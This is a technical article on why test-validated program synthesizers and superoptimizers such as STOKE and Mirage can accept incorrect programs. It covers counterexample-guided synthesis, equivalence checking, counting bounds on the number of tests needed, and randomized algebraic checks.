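# Incorrect programs accepted by test-validated synthesis and stochastic superoptimization

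## How a search accepts a program, and where a wrong one gets through

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do. Most modern synthesizers work by search. They generate large numbers of programs, run each one on a short list of inputs with known correct outputs, and keep the programs that get every output right. Superoptimizers, which look for a faster or shorter version of existing code, work in much the same way, and so do systems that draw many programs from a language model and keep those that pass a set of tests. All of these systems can accept a program that is right on every tested input but wrong on others.

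According to Gulwani, Polozov and Singh's survey *Program Synthesis* (2017), early synthesizers extracted a program from a proof that it met a complete logical description, so the program was correct by construction. But writing the description was often as hard as writing the program, so researchers turned to examples and tests, which are easy to supply but don't specify most of the program's behavior.

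### A 5-bit example

An exercise in the lecture slides of Piskac (2023), *Program Synthesis*, is small enough to check by hand. The task is to take a 5-bit number and turn its rightmost unbroken run of 1s into 0s. The slides give three input-output pairs (00101 → 00100, 01010 → 01000, 10110 → 10000) and the intended solution:

x AND (1 + (x OR (x − 1)))

For x = 10110, subtracting 1 gives 10101. ORing this with x gives 10111, which fills the zero to the right of the rightmost run of 1s. Adding 1 carries through the whole block and gives 11000. ANDing this with x keeps only the bits to the left of the run, giving 10000.

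The *specification* is what the program should do on every permitted input, here all 32 five-bit numbers, whether or not anyone has written it down. The three pairs form the *test set*. A *candidate* is a program that the search has proposed and not yet accepted. One possible candidate keeps only the highest 1 in the number and clears everything else:

| Input | Clear the rightmost run (intended) | Keep only the highest 1 |
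|---|---|---|
| 00101 (test) | 00100 | 00100 |
| 01010 (test) | 01000 | 01000 |
| 10110 (test) | 10000 | 10000 |
| 00100 | 00000 | 00100 |
| 10101 | 10100 | 10000 |

"Keep only the highest 1" is a *spurious program*: it passes every test in the test set but violates the specification on some other input. It is wrong on 21 of the 32 inputs, so its *error rate*, the probability that it is wrong on an input chosen uniformly at random, is about 66 percent. It passes all three tests because each test input has a lone 1 at the top and a single run of 1s somewhere below it, and the program is correct on every input of that form. A *false acceptance* occurs when the search returns a spurious program as its final result. The next section covers the probability that a program with a given error rate passes a given number of tests.

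Whether the search reaches the spurious program depends on its *grammar*, the rules for which programs it can build. With only the standard bit operations, the spurious program, "keep only the highest 1", takes a long formula of shifts and ORs, so a search that tries short formulas first will reach the intended program sooner. If the grammar also includes a single instruction that isolates the highest 1, the search will reach the spurious program first. A richer grammar is one way to increase *search breadth*, the number of distinct programs that the search can return or has examined.

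### Three kinds of tool

In *programming by example*, the user gives only a few input-output pairs. The best-known system is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel that fills in a column once the user has typed the first entries. Gulwani and colleagues note that, given the single pair "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", FlashFill may have millions of consistent programs to choose from, most of which overfit the example. In data-cleaning languages, the number can reach 10²⁰. Shriver, Elbaum and Stolee write in *At the End of Synthesis* that weak specifications made synthesis easier to adopt but left it with many candidates to narrow down. These tools therefore rank the consistent programs, sometimes with a function learned from earlier tasks, and return the top one rather than the first one found. The user checks the result and adds another example if something looks wrong.

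A *superoptimizer* starts from a working program, the *target*, and searches for a *rewrite* that computes the same function with fewer or faster instructions. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described the first one, which tried every instruction sequence of length one, then of length two, and so on. The compiler had produced nine instructions for a function that returns the sign of a number, and the superoptimizer found a version with four and no conditional jump. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) presented STOKE, which makes random edits to a program instead of trying every sequence, guided by a score that combines test results with estimated speed. STOKE could use a large part of the nearly 400 instruction types of a 64-bit Intel-style processor, whereas Massalin's searches used 10 to 15 at a time.

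Superoptimized code is hard to judge by eye. Piskac gives (x AND y) + ((x XOR y) shifted right by one) as a way to average two numbers without overflow. Gulwani and colleagues give a similar formula, (x OR y) − ((x XOR y) shifted right by one). The first rounds down and the second rounds up, so they differ by one whenever x + y is odd. If every test pair had an even sum, either formula would be accepted as a replacement for the other. A superoptimizer can in principle check whether the two are equivalent, because its target program is a complete specification, which a FlashFill user never supplies.

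*Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or *CEGIS*, makes settling that question part of the search. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, described the method in 2006 for a language called Sketch. The programmer writes a slow but clear specification and a fast program with holes in it, and the tool fills the holes. One component proposes values that work on the inputs collected so far. Another looks for a *counterexample*, an input on which the completed program departs from the specification. Each counterexample is added to the test set, so the tool finds failures that a FlashFill user would have to notice unaided.

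### The loop, step by step

CEGIS needs a written specification for the 5-bit task, because the three pairs don't determine what 00100 should become. The specification can be a slow program that starts at the right end, skips any 0s, changes each 1 to 0, and stops at the next 0. Suppose also that the grammar includes the instruction that isolates the top bit and that the search tries short programs first.

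1. The search proposes "keep only the highest 1", which passes all three tests.
2. The checker compares this candidate with the slow program over all inputs and returns the counterexample 00100. The candidate leaves the number unchanged, and the specification requires 00000.
3. The pair 00100 → 00000 joins the test set, which now has four members.
4. The search runs again on the larger set. It can no longer propose "keep only the highest 1", nor any other program that gets 00100 wrong.

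The next candidate may well be wrong too. An example is the short formula x AND top(x − 1), where "top" keeps only the highest 1. The formula returns the highest 1 of any number with at least two 1s, and zero for every other number. It passes all four tests but is wrong on 16 of the 32 inputs. The checker might return 10101, for which the specification requires 10100 and the formula gives 10000. Suppose the search then finds the intended formula after this fifth test is added. The checker finds no input on which the formula differs from the slow program, and the loop ends.

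A run recorded in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, shows the same pattern. The goal was a program that returns the maximum of two integers, x and y, and the search started with no tests. It proposed x, y, the constant 1 and x + y in turn, and the checker returned a counterexample to each. The fifth proposal, "if x ≤ y then y, else x", was correct. The search had built about 200 expressions by then, and the tests eliminated nearly all of them. But four of the five candidates that passed every test then in the set were wrong. The proof step rejected each of the four with one call to the checker. Without that step, a search that stopped at the first candidate to pass would have returned one of them.

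The loop must end if there are finitely many inputs. Solar-Lezama and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, every input turns up once as a counterexample, and the test set is then the whole specification. For the 5-bit task, that means at most 32 rounds. Real runs stop far earlier. One of their benchmarks, an error-detection code on 32-bit inputs, took 511 rounds, although over four billion inputs were possible, and a variant with fewer unknowns took 25. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) shows that the loop also terminates whenever the class of candidate programs is finite, and that it may run forever when the class is infinite. The theory assumes that the checker always answers correctly.

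### Why tests come first

An *equivalence checker* tries to prove that two programs agree on all inputs or to find an input on which they differ. Most checkers rely on an *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), an automatic prover for formulas about integers, bit strings and similar data. Given a formula, the solver returns values that make it true, reports that no such values exist, or runs out of time.

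STOKE's checker tests whether the target and the rewrite are equivalent by building a formula. It represents registers and memory as strings of bits and constrains both programs to start from the same values. For every instruction in either program, it adds a constraint linking the state before to the state after. The last constraint requires the two programs to end with different outputs. If the solver finds values that satisfy every constraint, those values are a counterexample, and STOKE turns them into a new test. If no such values exist, the programs are equivalent.

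A program with a five-bit input doesn't need a solver, because a computer can run all 32 possible inputs. A single 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and trying them all at half a million runs a second would take over a million years. A proof covers every value, but it takes much longer than a test. On STOKE's benchmarks, Schkufza and colleagues measured well below 100 proofs a second, compared with just under 500,000 test runs. STOKE uses 32 tests per target by default, so running all of them on a candidate takes less than a hundredth of the time of a proof, and STOKE rejects most bad candidates before running them all. Massalin reported a similar difference in 1987, with about 40 programs a second using a logical equivalence check and 50,000 using tests.

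Running a test means executing a handful of instructions on one set of numbers. A proof has to cover all possible numbers at once, and some operations make its formula very large. In Massalin's checker, an addition or a multiplication written out in Boolean logic had on the order of 2³¹ terms. A quarter of a century later, the solver behind STOKE still failed to finish on code with two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions, and some of the benchmarks had four. Schkufza and colleagues therefore treated each such operation as an unknown function that gives equal results for equal inputs. This is safe because two programs that agree whatever "multiply" means must also agree for real multiplication, but the checker will reject some correct rewrites that depend on how multiplication behaves.

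The usual arrangement follows from these speeds: tests screen every candidate, and the checker sees only the few that pass.

### Where a spurious program becomes the output

When a search requires a sound proof of the full specification after the tests, an incorrect program that passes the tests wastes some time but never reaches the user. An incorrect program can be accepted only if this process has a gap, which can occur in four places.

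**No check follows the tests.** Massalin switched off the superoptimizer's logical check and inspected the results by hand, because programs seldom passed the tests and then failed the check, and because the logical expressions for most programs of interest were too large to fit in memory. The paper reports that its author "has yet to find an incorrect program". That record is encouraging, but the tests were hand-picked, and those for the sign function included every integer from −1024 to 1024. The programs were also only about 4 to 13 instructions long, so a person could read them through. The record is weak evidence about a system that returns long programs unread. In such a system, the only evidence of false acceptance comes afterwards, from users or from *held-out tests*, which researchers keep from the search and use only to judge its results.

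**The check is bounded.** A *bounded verification* is a proof that covers only inputs, loop counts or number sizes up to a fixed limit. Lecture slides from the University of Washington list such weaker guarantees among the usual drawbacks of synthesizing from examples. Sketch, for example, unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and works with numbers of a fixed width. Solar-Lezama and colleagues used it to synthesize code that counts the 1s in a 16-bit word, and the proof holds for 16 bits. The code contains 16-bit constants, so the same four lines would return 16 instead of 32 on a 32-bit word of all 1s. Their version of Karatsuba's algorithm, a fast way to multiply large integers, is also proved for only one small size. They state that the code works for all sizes and leave the mechanical proof to future work. The two proofs have the same form, and a user can't tell from either one whether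 the code is safe to use beyond the limit.

**The checker has a bug.** Solvers are large programs with bugs of their own. If a solver wrongly reports that a differing input exists, the synthesizer throws away a good candidate. If it wrongly reports that none exists, the synthesizer accepts a wrong program on the strength of a false proof. Researchers look for such bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a solver large numbers of machine-generated formulas. *Once4All* (2025) reports 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, two widely used SMT solvers. Developers confirmed 43 of them. Four were soundness bugs, the class that includes false proofs. Three of the Z3 bugs, not necessarily soundness bugs, had gone unnoticed for over six years. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reports 20 more bugs in each solver, found in a six-month campaign. One was a new soundness bug in Z3, which the maintainers quickly fixed. Z3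 reported a solution that did not exist, an error that would make a synthesizer reject a good program rather than accept a wrong one. Triggering the bug also took a formula mixing integers with cosines, which an equivalence checker for machine code is unlikely to send to a solver. Solver bugs are a real risk, but it looks small compared with the risk of having no check.

An equivalence checker can also accept a wrong program even when its solver is sound, because the proof is about a model of the machine. STOKE's model assumes that code accesses the stack, a region of working memory, only at constant distances from a reference address. If code breaks this assumption, the proof doesn't guarantee that the programs are equivalent.

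**The written specification is only the examples.** Suppose the user supplies only the three pairs from the 5-bit exercise. A perfect checker will then certify "keep only the highest 1", since the program meets every stated requirement. Only the user knows what else the program should do, so the tool has to ask. It can look for a *distinguishing input*, on which two programs that both fit the examples give different outputs, and ask the user for the correct output. In the exercise, 00100 is such an input, and the answer "00000" rules out the spurious program. FlashProg, a tool for extracting data from text files, asks its users questions of this kind. Gulwani and colleagues also describe a method that repeats the question until all the remaining programs agree on every input, which took at most 25 rounds for bit-manipulating code. If the grammar contains no correct program, the questions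 may still leave a single incorrect one, which only a check against the full specification can detect.

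## What counting arguments predict about tests and search breadth

A wrong program can pass a short list of tests by luck. Suppose a tester picks each input independently at random, and a program has error rate ε. The program passes one test with probability 1 − ε and all n tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

In the 5-bit exercise, two incorrect formulas pass the three tests on the slides, but three random tests would probably have ruled out either one. "Keep only the highest 1" agrees with the intended function on 11 of the 32 inputs, so it would pass three random tests with probability (11/32)³, or about 4 percent. The other formula, x AND top(x − 1), is right on half the inputs and would pass one time in eight.

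A four percent risk is small for one program, but a search tries many. The expected number of spurious programs is the sum of (1 − ε)ⁿ over all wrong candidates, where ε is each candidate's own error rate. This holds even when the candidates are similar, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

If a search tries a billion candidates, each wrong on 10 percent of inputs, each one passes STOKE's default of 32 tests with probability 0.9³², or 3.4 percent, so about 34 million wrong programs pass. With 100 tests the number drops to about 27,000, and with 197 it drops below one. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the number of wrong programs that pass, while each extra test removes a tenth of those that remain.

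Real candidates have different error rates. Suppose the search space also contains a thousand programs that are wrong on only 0.1 percent of inputs. After 32 tests, about 970 of them remain, along with 34 million of the original billion. After 200 tests, fewer than one of the billion is expected to remain, but about 820 of the thousand still do. A longer test list leaves fewer incorrect programs, but those that remain fail more rarely, so a user is less likely to notice.

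The benefit of extra tests therefore depends on how error rates are spread among the candidates. *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write kernels (routines for graphics processors, or GPUs), includes a small experiment on this. Of 100 generated kernels, 31 crashed, failed to compile or returned output of the wrong shape. Another 19 gave wrong values on all 5 random inputs in a short run and on all 100 in a long one. The remaining 50 passed every test in both runs. A kernel with a 10 percent error rate would pass all 5 tests 59 percent of the time and almost never pass all 100, but no kernel passed the short run and failed the long one.

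The 95 extra tests caught nothing, likely in part because a single test of a kernel covers a whole array of numbers, so a fault that affects one number in a thousand shows up in nearly every test. The 50 programs that passed could still be incorrect, since a program with a 3 percent error rate passes 100 random tests about one time in twenty.

### How many tests are enough

The same arithmetic can be turned around to find how many tests would eliminate every seriously wrong program at once. Let H be the set of programs the search can return and |H| their number. Choose a tolerable error rate ε and a tolerable risk δ, and call a program bad if its error rate is above ε. Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, gives the proof in three steps:

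1. One bad program passes m random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad programs, so the probability that any of them passes is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. Requiring this to be less than δ and solving for m gives m > (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

*SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) traces the bound to *Occam's razor* (Blumer and colleagues, 1987) and presents a synthesizer that recalculates the bound as examples come in. *Occam's razor*, which is about learning in general, showed that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest explanation of the data is also a fast method for learning to predict.

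For a billion programs, a 10 percent error rate and a 1 percent risk, the bound requires 254 tests. Because |H| appears only inside a logarithm, each doubling of the space adds (ln 2)/ε tests, about seven here, and making the space a thousand times larger adds about 69. If the tester tolerates errors on only 1 percent of inputs, each doubling adds about 69 tests, which is still few for a processor that can run hundreds of thousands of tests a second.

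A broad search is therefore workable if the test set grows with it. With a fixed test set, making the search space a thousand times larger can multiply the expected number of spurious programs by a thousand. With 32 tests and a billion programs, the formula guarantees only that the result's error rate is below 79 percent, a bound too weak to be useful.

The logarithm no longer keeps the bound small when the grammar can express almost any function. Kanade's extreme case is a program that memorizes the tests, returning the stored answer for each test input and 0 for every other input. Such a program can pass any test set without generalizing beyond it. A grammar that can express every function from 5-bit numbers to 5-bit numbers contains 2¹⁶⁰ functions. For this grammar, the bound requires more than 1,100 random tests, so it would be simpler to test all 32 possible inputs.

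### Where the guarantee stops

The bound limits how often the returned program is wrong, but any ε above zero allows some errors. An optimized routine with an error rate of one in a million gives about a thousand wrong answers in a billion calls.

A program that is wrong on only one 64-bit input has an error rate of 2⁻⁶⁴. A tester would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ random tests for an even chance of hitting that input, which is as impractical as trying every input. Programmers know some inputs that can trigger such faults, such as zero, the largest integer, and the most negative integer, whose negation overflows. A hand-picked test can find such a fault immediately, but the bound doesn't account for hand-picked tests because its proof assumes random ones.

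The tests must also come from the distribution that matters. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examine a machine-written kernel that passed KernelBench's check despite an obvious error. For each output, the kernel should add 64 numbers and feed the sum to GELU, a function that is almost flat for large negative inputs. A wrong loop bound makes the kernel add only 32 of the numbers.

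With the benchmark's random inputs, even the half sums mostly fall between −10 and −4, where GELU returns practically zero. The error would exceed the permitted difference of 0.01 only if a half sum rose above about −2.7. Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 outputs. No half sum rose above −3.7, and the right and wrong outputs differed by at most 0.0005. Under that distribution the kernel's error rate is practically zero, so a thousand more tests would probably pass too, but inputs that make the sums positive would expose the error immediately.

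The bound also requires H to be fixed before anyone draws the tests. If a designer adjusts the grammar until the tests pass, or a language model has already read the tests, the results are no longer independent evidence. The counterexamples in a CEGIS loop don't meet this condition either, because the checker picks each one to refute a particular candidate. CEGIS doesn't need the bound, because its guarantee comes from the final proof.

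### What a larger grammar does

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, study the CEGIS case without using probability. Their "potential for overfitting", written Ω, is the number of spurious expressions in the grammar, meaning those that fit the given examples but violate the specification. If a grammar has exactly one expression for each of the 2¹⁶⁰ functions in the 5-bit case, three examples fix three outputs and leave 29 free. Then 32²⁹ expressions fit the examples and only one of them is correct, so Ω is about 4 × 10⁴³.

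Enlarging a grammar can never reduce Ω for the same specification and examples, because every spurious expression in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one. The smaller grammar is not always safer, though, because it may contain no correct program. In that case, every program that passes is spurious, and enlarging the grammar may be the only way to get a right answer.

A further theorem shows that overfitting is unavoidable once a grammar can express enough different functions. A set of m examples singles out a function if no other function in the grammar fits them. Each set can single out at most one function, so the grammar can't have more functions that can be singled out than there are sets of m examples. In the 5-bit case there are about 163 million sets of three examples, so a grammar that expresses more functions than that must include at least one that no three examples can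 single out. If that function is the specification, Ω is above zero whichever three examples the user supplies.

The "no-free-lunch" theorems apply similar counting to the search itself. Padhi and colleagues assume a deterministic synthesizer, so the counterexamples seen so far determine its next proposal. If it may see at most m counterexamples, the number of possible sequences limits how many different programs it can propose. For three counterexamples in the 5-bit case, the limit is about 976 million. If the grammar expresses more functions than the limit, the synthesizer never proposes some of them within m counterexamples, and it fails when one of those is the specification. A different synthesizer would succeed immediately if its first guess were that function, so no synthesizer can be best on every problem.

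These results are exact, but they predict little about everyday use. They prove that each synthesizer has a hard problem, which may be one that nobody would ever pose. Ω also gives every spurious expression equal weight, whether the search would reach it first or never. In a CEGIS loop with a sound checker, spurious candidates only add extra rounds, an overhead that Padhi and colleagues also measured on real synthesizers.

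The definition excludes programming by example, where any program that fits the examples meets the written specification. The count still makes sense if "specification" means what the user intended. In FlashFill, for example, Ω would then be the number of wrong programs that the tool could return.

### Space, attempts and the choice among survivors

"Search breadth" can refer to the size of the search space or to the number of candidates the search has tried. People often conflate these two and the selection rule, which determines which passing program the search returns. Each affects the risk of false acceptance differently.

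A huge space does no harm if the search looks at only a small part of it, in an order fixed beforehand. The standard example is searching from the shortest program upward. For this case, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the bound in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, in which the number of tests grows with the length of the shortest correct program. Longer programs don't affect this number because the search stops before it reaches them. For a program of 10 characters from an alphabet of 128, a 10 percent error rate and a 1 percent risk, their formula gives 585 tests. The search is impractical, however, because there are about 10²¹ such strings, and running one test on each at half a million a second would take about 75 million years.

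Suppose that each proposal is correct with probability c and is otherwise wrong on 10 percent of inputs. Among the proposals that pass n random tests, the expected numbers of correct and spurious programs are in the ratio c to (1 − c) × 0.9ⁿ. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of attempts, because more attempts add programs of both kinds in the same proportion. The table gives the share of passing programs that are correct.

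| Chance that a proposal is correct | Correct share after 32 tests | Correct share after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 99.7% |
| 3 in 10 | 93% | 99.99% |

When a larger share of a search's proposals are correct, a program that passes the same tests is more likely to be correct, even if the search draws on a much larger language. Raising that share from one in a million to three in ten helps more than tripling the number of tests does.

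When the search cannot reach a correct program, more attempts raise the risk that it returns a wrong one instead of reporting failure. A single wrong proposal has a 3.4 percent chance of passing all 32 tests. If the proposals fail on unrelated inputs, the chance that at least one passes is about 30 percent after 10 attempts and 97 percent after 100.

The number of attempts also matters when the selection rule favors some survivors over others, as a superoptimizer's does by choosing the fastest program that passes. Consider a function that adds two numbers and limits the result to 255. If no test pair has a sum above 255, a program that only adds will pass. Suppose 99 correct versions also pass, each slower because it needs an extra instruction to apply the limit. A random choice would return the spurious program 1 percent of the time, but choosing the fastest would return it every time.

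The example is typical of the problem, because a spurious program can skip any required work that the tests don't exercise. The fastest spurious program may therefore be faster than any correct program could be, and a longer search has more chances to find it. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, warn of a similar case, in which a kernel that omits a clipping step, which limits values to a range, may look acceptable on some test inputs although it makes the model less accurate. The half-sum kernel also skips work, but the missing step would have taken very little time, so that kernel is better evidence of weak tests than of selection for speed.

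A preference for short programs can lower or raise the risk of accepting an incorrect one. There are few short programs, so it is less likely that an incorrect one will pass the tests by accident, which is why the shortest-first bound works. In straight-line machine code, however, the shortest program is often also the fastest, and it may be spurious, as in the 5-bit exercise. Which effect is stronger depends on the number of tests. With as many tests as the bound requires, probably no program with an error rate above ε passes them all, so the search cannot select one. With fewer tests, a preference for speed can lead the search to an incorrect program that is faster because it skips a step.

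Language models are one source of better proposals. In Singhal and colleagues' method, a model is given some of the labelled examples and generates candidate programs. The method then uses a separate set of examples to choose which candidate to keep, without returning the results to the model. Because this second set doesn't influence the candidates, the bound applies to it with the number of candidates in place of |H|. Choosing among a thousand programs, at the same error rate and risk as before, takes 116 tests, however many programs the model could have generated. This substitution would no longer be valid if the model received the results and revised its programs.

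The method often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples on tasks such as parity and primality. In one recorded run, the model started with simple guesses about digits, moved on to remainders, and finished with the Miller–Rabin primality test. Because Miller–Rabin is a textbook algorithm, the result is good evidence about familiar tasks but weaker evidence about superoptimizers, which are meant to find code that nobody has written before.

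### Programs that can't be almost right

Random testing is weak mainly because a program can be wrong on only a tiny share of inputs. This can't happen with some algebraic programs, because if two programs compute different low-degree polynomials, their outputs differ on almost all inputs.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability that two programs computing different polynomials agree on a random input. The difference of the two polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of some degree d, and the programs agree only where it equals zero. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d zeros, so an input chosen at random from a set S is one of them with probability at most d/|S|. The same bound holds for any number of variables. The proof treats the polynomial as one in a single variable, whose coefficients are polynomials in the other variables, and repeats the argument.

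In *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, Lipton (2009) recalls that he and Richard DeMillo published a slightly weaker version of the lemma in 1978, before Schwartz and Zippel published theirs. They wrote it for software engineers interested in program testing. A method without randomness may have to evaluate a polynomial in n variables at (d + 1)ⁿ points.

The arithmetic usually takes place in a *finite field*, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, where division works and nothing needs rounding. For polynomials of degree at most 10 and the prime 2³¹ − 1, a wrong program passes one random test with probability below five in a billion. Out of a billion wrong candidates, fewer than five should pass the first test, and the expected number that also pass a second is about two in a hundred million, compared with the 34 million left after 32 tests in the ordinary case above.

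The lemma applies usefully to programs made only of additions, subtractions and multiplications, provided that the degree is small compared with the field, but generally not to programs with comparisons. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, so a program that omits it is still right on every positive input. ReLU also has no natural meaning modulo a prime, where there are no negative numbers in the usual sense. Bit operations such as AND and XOR are polynomials modulo 2, but that field has only two elements, so the lemma's bound of d/2 is no help once the degree d reaches 2. The lemma therefore doesn't help with the 5-bit exercise or with most of the machine code that STOKE handles.

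It does help with neural networks, which rely heavily on matrix multiplication. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mirage*, describe a superoptimizer for tensor programs, which compute with large arrays of numbers. Its random check covers programs built from three kinds of operation:

- operations that are linear in each input separately, such as matrix multiplication and convolution
- division
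- exponentiation, at most once on any path from an input to an output

Mirage's check allows only one exponentiation on a path because of how it represents numbers. It chooses two primes, p and q, such that q divides p − 1, and represents each number by a pair, one part modulo p and the other modulo q. To exponentiate, it takes a random ω satisfying ω^q = 1 modulo p and raises it to the power given by the part modulo q. The result has only a part modulo p, and a second exponentiation would need the part modulo q.

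Exponentials weaken the guarantee a good deal. Wu and colleagues write the difference between two programs as a sum of k terms, each a fraction multiplied by an exponential. If the programs differ, one test misses the difference with probability at most about 1 − 1/k. For k = 10, a wrong program could pass a test up to about 90 percent of the time, as in the example of a billion candidates. But under the theorem, a wrong program also fails each test with probability at least about 1/k, so repeated tests can reduce the risk of accepting it as far as the user likes. The number of tests needed to reduce that risk to δ grows with k × ln(1/δ).

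Mirage doesn't apply the full guarantee during its search. The theorem requires q to be larger than d × k⁴, but the implementation uses p = 227 and q = 113 to keep the arithmetic fast. Even with d = 1, the theorem covers sums of at most three terms. Mirage also runs one test instead of many, although it compares every element of the output. Wu and colleagues had seen no wrong program accepted in practice, and they planned to add a full-strength check for the program the search finally selects. That would be the right place for it, since checking one program takes much less computation than checking millions.

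*Racer* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies to Mirage's own representation of the program. Even the full-strength check would therefore miss bugs in the step that turns this representation into GPU code. It would also miss rounding errors, which don't occur in a finite field.

Other tools have moved from random tests to algebraic rules. *Prism* (2026) searches over programs whose array sizes are still undecided. Random tests need definite sizes, so it tries to derive one program from the other using known identities. Comblik, Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Graph Superoptimization Transfer?*, adapted Mirage to a Huawei processor and also made a rule-based checker the default, because the random check ran too slowly on the host computer. Their checker can fail to recognize a correct program if its rules lack a needed identity. The search may then miss a faster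 program, but the checker won't accept an incorrect one if its rules are sound.

For part of this class, a computer can check equivalence with no chance of error. Driscoll and colleagues proved that a computer can always decide whether a sum of terms, each a polynomial multiplied by the exponential of a polynomial, equals zero everywhere. Their checker, Volta, expresses the outputs of two kernels as formulas over exact real numbers and compares them. It took less than three minutes on every benchmark, including matrix multiplication, convolution and attention.

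## What equivalence checkers found when they re-examined test-passing programs

The counting arguments can predict how many wrong programs will pass a test set only if we know how often each wrong program fails, and nobody knows that before a search begins. Tools that attempt a proof after the tests provide a measurement instead. Their solver receives only programs that have passed the tests, and it considers all inputs, so a counterexample shows that the program is spurious. The *refutation rate* is the share of these test-passing programs that the solver refutes.

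Other evidence is less direct. Held-out tests can miss the same faults as the original tests did, and user reports cover only errors somebody noticed. A counterexample is also easy to confirm, since anyone can run both programs on it and compare the outputs.

Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer accepted programs based on tests alone, so it produced no equivalence-checking results. Bansal and Aiken's *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006) added a solver to check programs that passed the tests. As Schkufza and colleagues describe it, the tool enumerated short instruction sequences for 32-bit Intel-style processors, used tests to pick out the promising ones, and sent those to a solver to prove or refute. It found replacements of up to three instructions for sequences of up to six and stored them in a database. Proving each entry matters because a wrong one could damage every program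 that contains the sequence it replaces.

### How STOKE decides what to prove

STOKE also runs tests before the solver, but it searches by random walk instead of enumeration. It keeps one current rewrite of at most 50 instructions and proposes one random edit at a time. About half of the edits change a single operand, such as a register or a constant. The others change an instruction's operation, swap two instructions, or replace a whole instruction with a random one or an empty slot.

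STOKE calculates a penalty for each proposal by running it on the tests, 32 by default, and counting the output bits that differ from the target's. If the target returns 1100 and the proposal returns 1010, that test adds 2 to the penalty. Invalid memory accesses, floating-point exceptions and reads of undefined values add small amounts.

The Metropolis rule, a standard device in random search, then decides whether the proposal replaces the current rewrite. A proposal with the same or a lower cost always does. If the cost rises by Δ, the proposal replaces the current rewrite with probability e^(−βΔ), where STOKE sets β to 0.1. One extra wrong bit therefore gets through about 90 percent of the time, ten extra bits 37 percent of the time, and fifty less than 1 percent. By accepting some bad edits, the search can leave a program that no single edit improves. (One formula in the paper prints a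 ratio of the two costs, but the rest of the derivation requires their difference.)

This rule also lets STOKE abandon a bad proposal before running all its tests. It draws the random number first and calculates the highest cost it would accept. If the current cost is 20 and the draw is 0.5, the limit is 20 − ln(0.5)/0.1, or about 27, and STOKE stops testing once the running total passes that limit. On one benchmark, this shortcut nearly tripled the number of proposals per second.

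STOKE compares the target's output with whichever of the rewrite's registers holds the closest value, and adds a penalty of 3 if that is the wrong register. Checking only the correct register would penalize some nearly correct programs too heavily, because a rewrite that computes the right 64-bit value but leaves it in the wrong register could be counted as having dozens of wrong bits. The penalty of 3 keeps such a program's total above zero, so it still doesn't count as passing.

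The solver enters through a cost function with three cases:

- If any test has a nonzero cost, the correctness cost is the total over the tests, and STOKE doesn't call the solver.
- If every test has zero cost and the solver proves equivalence, the correctness cost is 0.
- If every test has zero cost and the solver finds no proof, the correctness cost is 1.

The cost function thus assigns a refuted program no higher a cost than a program with a single wrong bit. The search adds the counterexample to the test set, as in CEGIS, but may well continue from the refuted program.

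Schkufza and colleagues split the search into two phases because small edits rarely lead from a compiler's code to a different algorithm. The *synthesis* phase starts from random instructions and ignores speed. The *optimization* phase starts from code that is already correct, either the target or a result of synthesis, and also penalizes estimated running time. Each phase ran for 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

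STOKE's main example is Montgomery multiplication, a routine used in cryptography. Even at its highest optimization setting, the standard compiler gcc built a 128-bit product from four 64-bit multiplications. STOKE found an 11-instruction version that uses one hardware multiplication and runs 1.6 times as fast. The solver proved this version equivalent to the original 116 lines of unoptimized code, which a person would have had little chance of confirming by eye.

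### Few failed proofs

Because proofs are so much slower than tests, STOKE's arrangement works only if most programs that pass the tests are correct. Schkufza and colleagues report that the number of failed proofs needed to obtain a reliable test set was "quite low", but they give no count. That number also describes how many counterexamples the tests needed, not what fraction of test-passing programs were refuted.

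Even so, it suggests that the wrong candidates were usually wrong on a large share of inputs. In the earlier example of a billion programs, each wrong on 10 percent of inputs, 34 million passed 32 tests. For fewer than one in a billion to pass, each program would have to be wrong on nearly half of all inputs. That is plausible for much of the code STOKE handles, because a mistake in a chain of 64-bit arithmetic usually changes the result on almost every input, and a test compares all 64 bits.

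Tests are more likely to accept a wrong program when the function has a yes-or-no answer. One of STOKE's benchmarks decides whether an integer is a power of two, which is true of only 32 of the roughly four billion 32-bit integers. If the tests are uniformly random, as they are by default, a set of 32 would catch a program that always answers "no" about once in four million tries. A solver would refute that program at once by returning a power of two. One failed proof gives the test set an input that random testing would almost never find, which may be why STOKE needed so few failed proofs. STOKE's actual rewrite for this benchmark counts the 1s in the number with a dedicated instruction.

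A program can also mislead the search without passing the tests. Another benchmark rounds a number up to the next power of two. The correct answer has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. Its cost over 32 tests is 32, whereas random 32-bit outputs would get about 16 bits wrong per test, for a total near 500. An edit that moved the search toward the real algorithm but left five wrong bits per test would raise the cost by 128, and the Metropolis rule would accept it about three times in a million.

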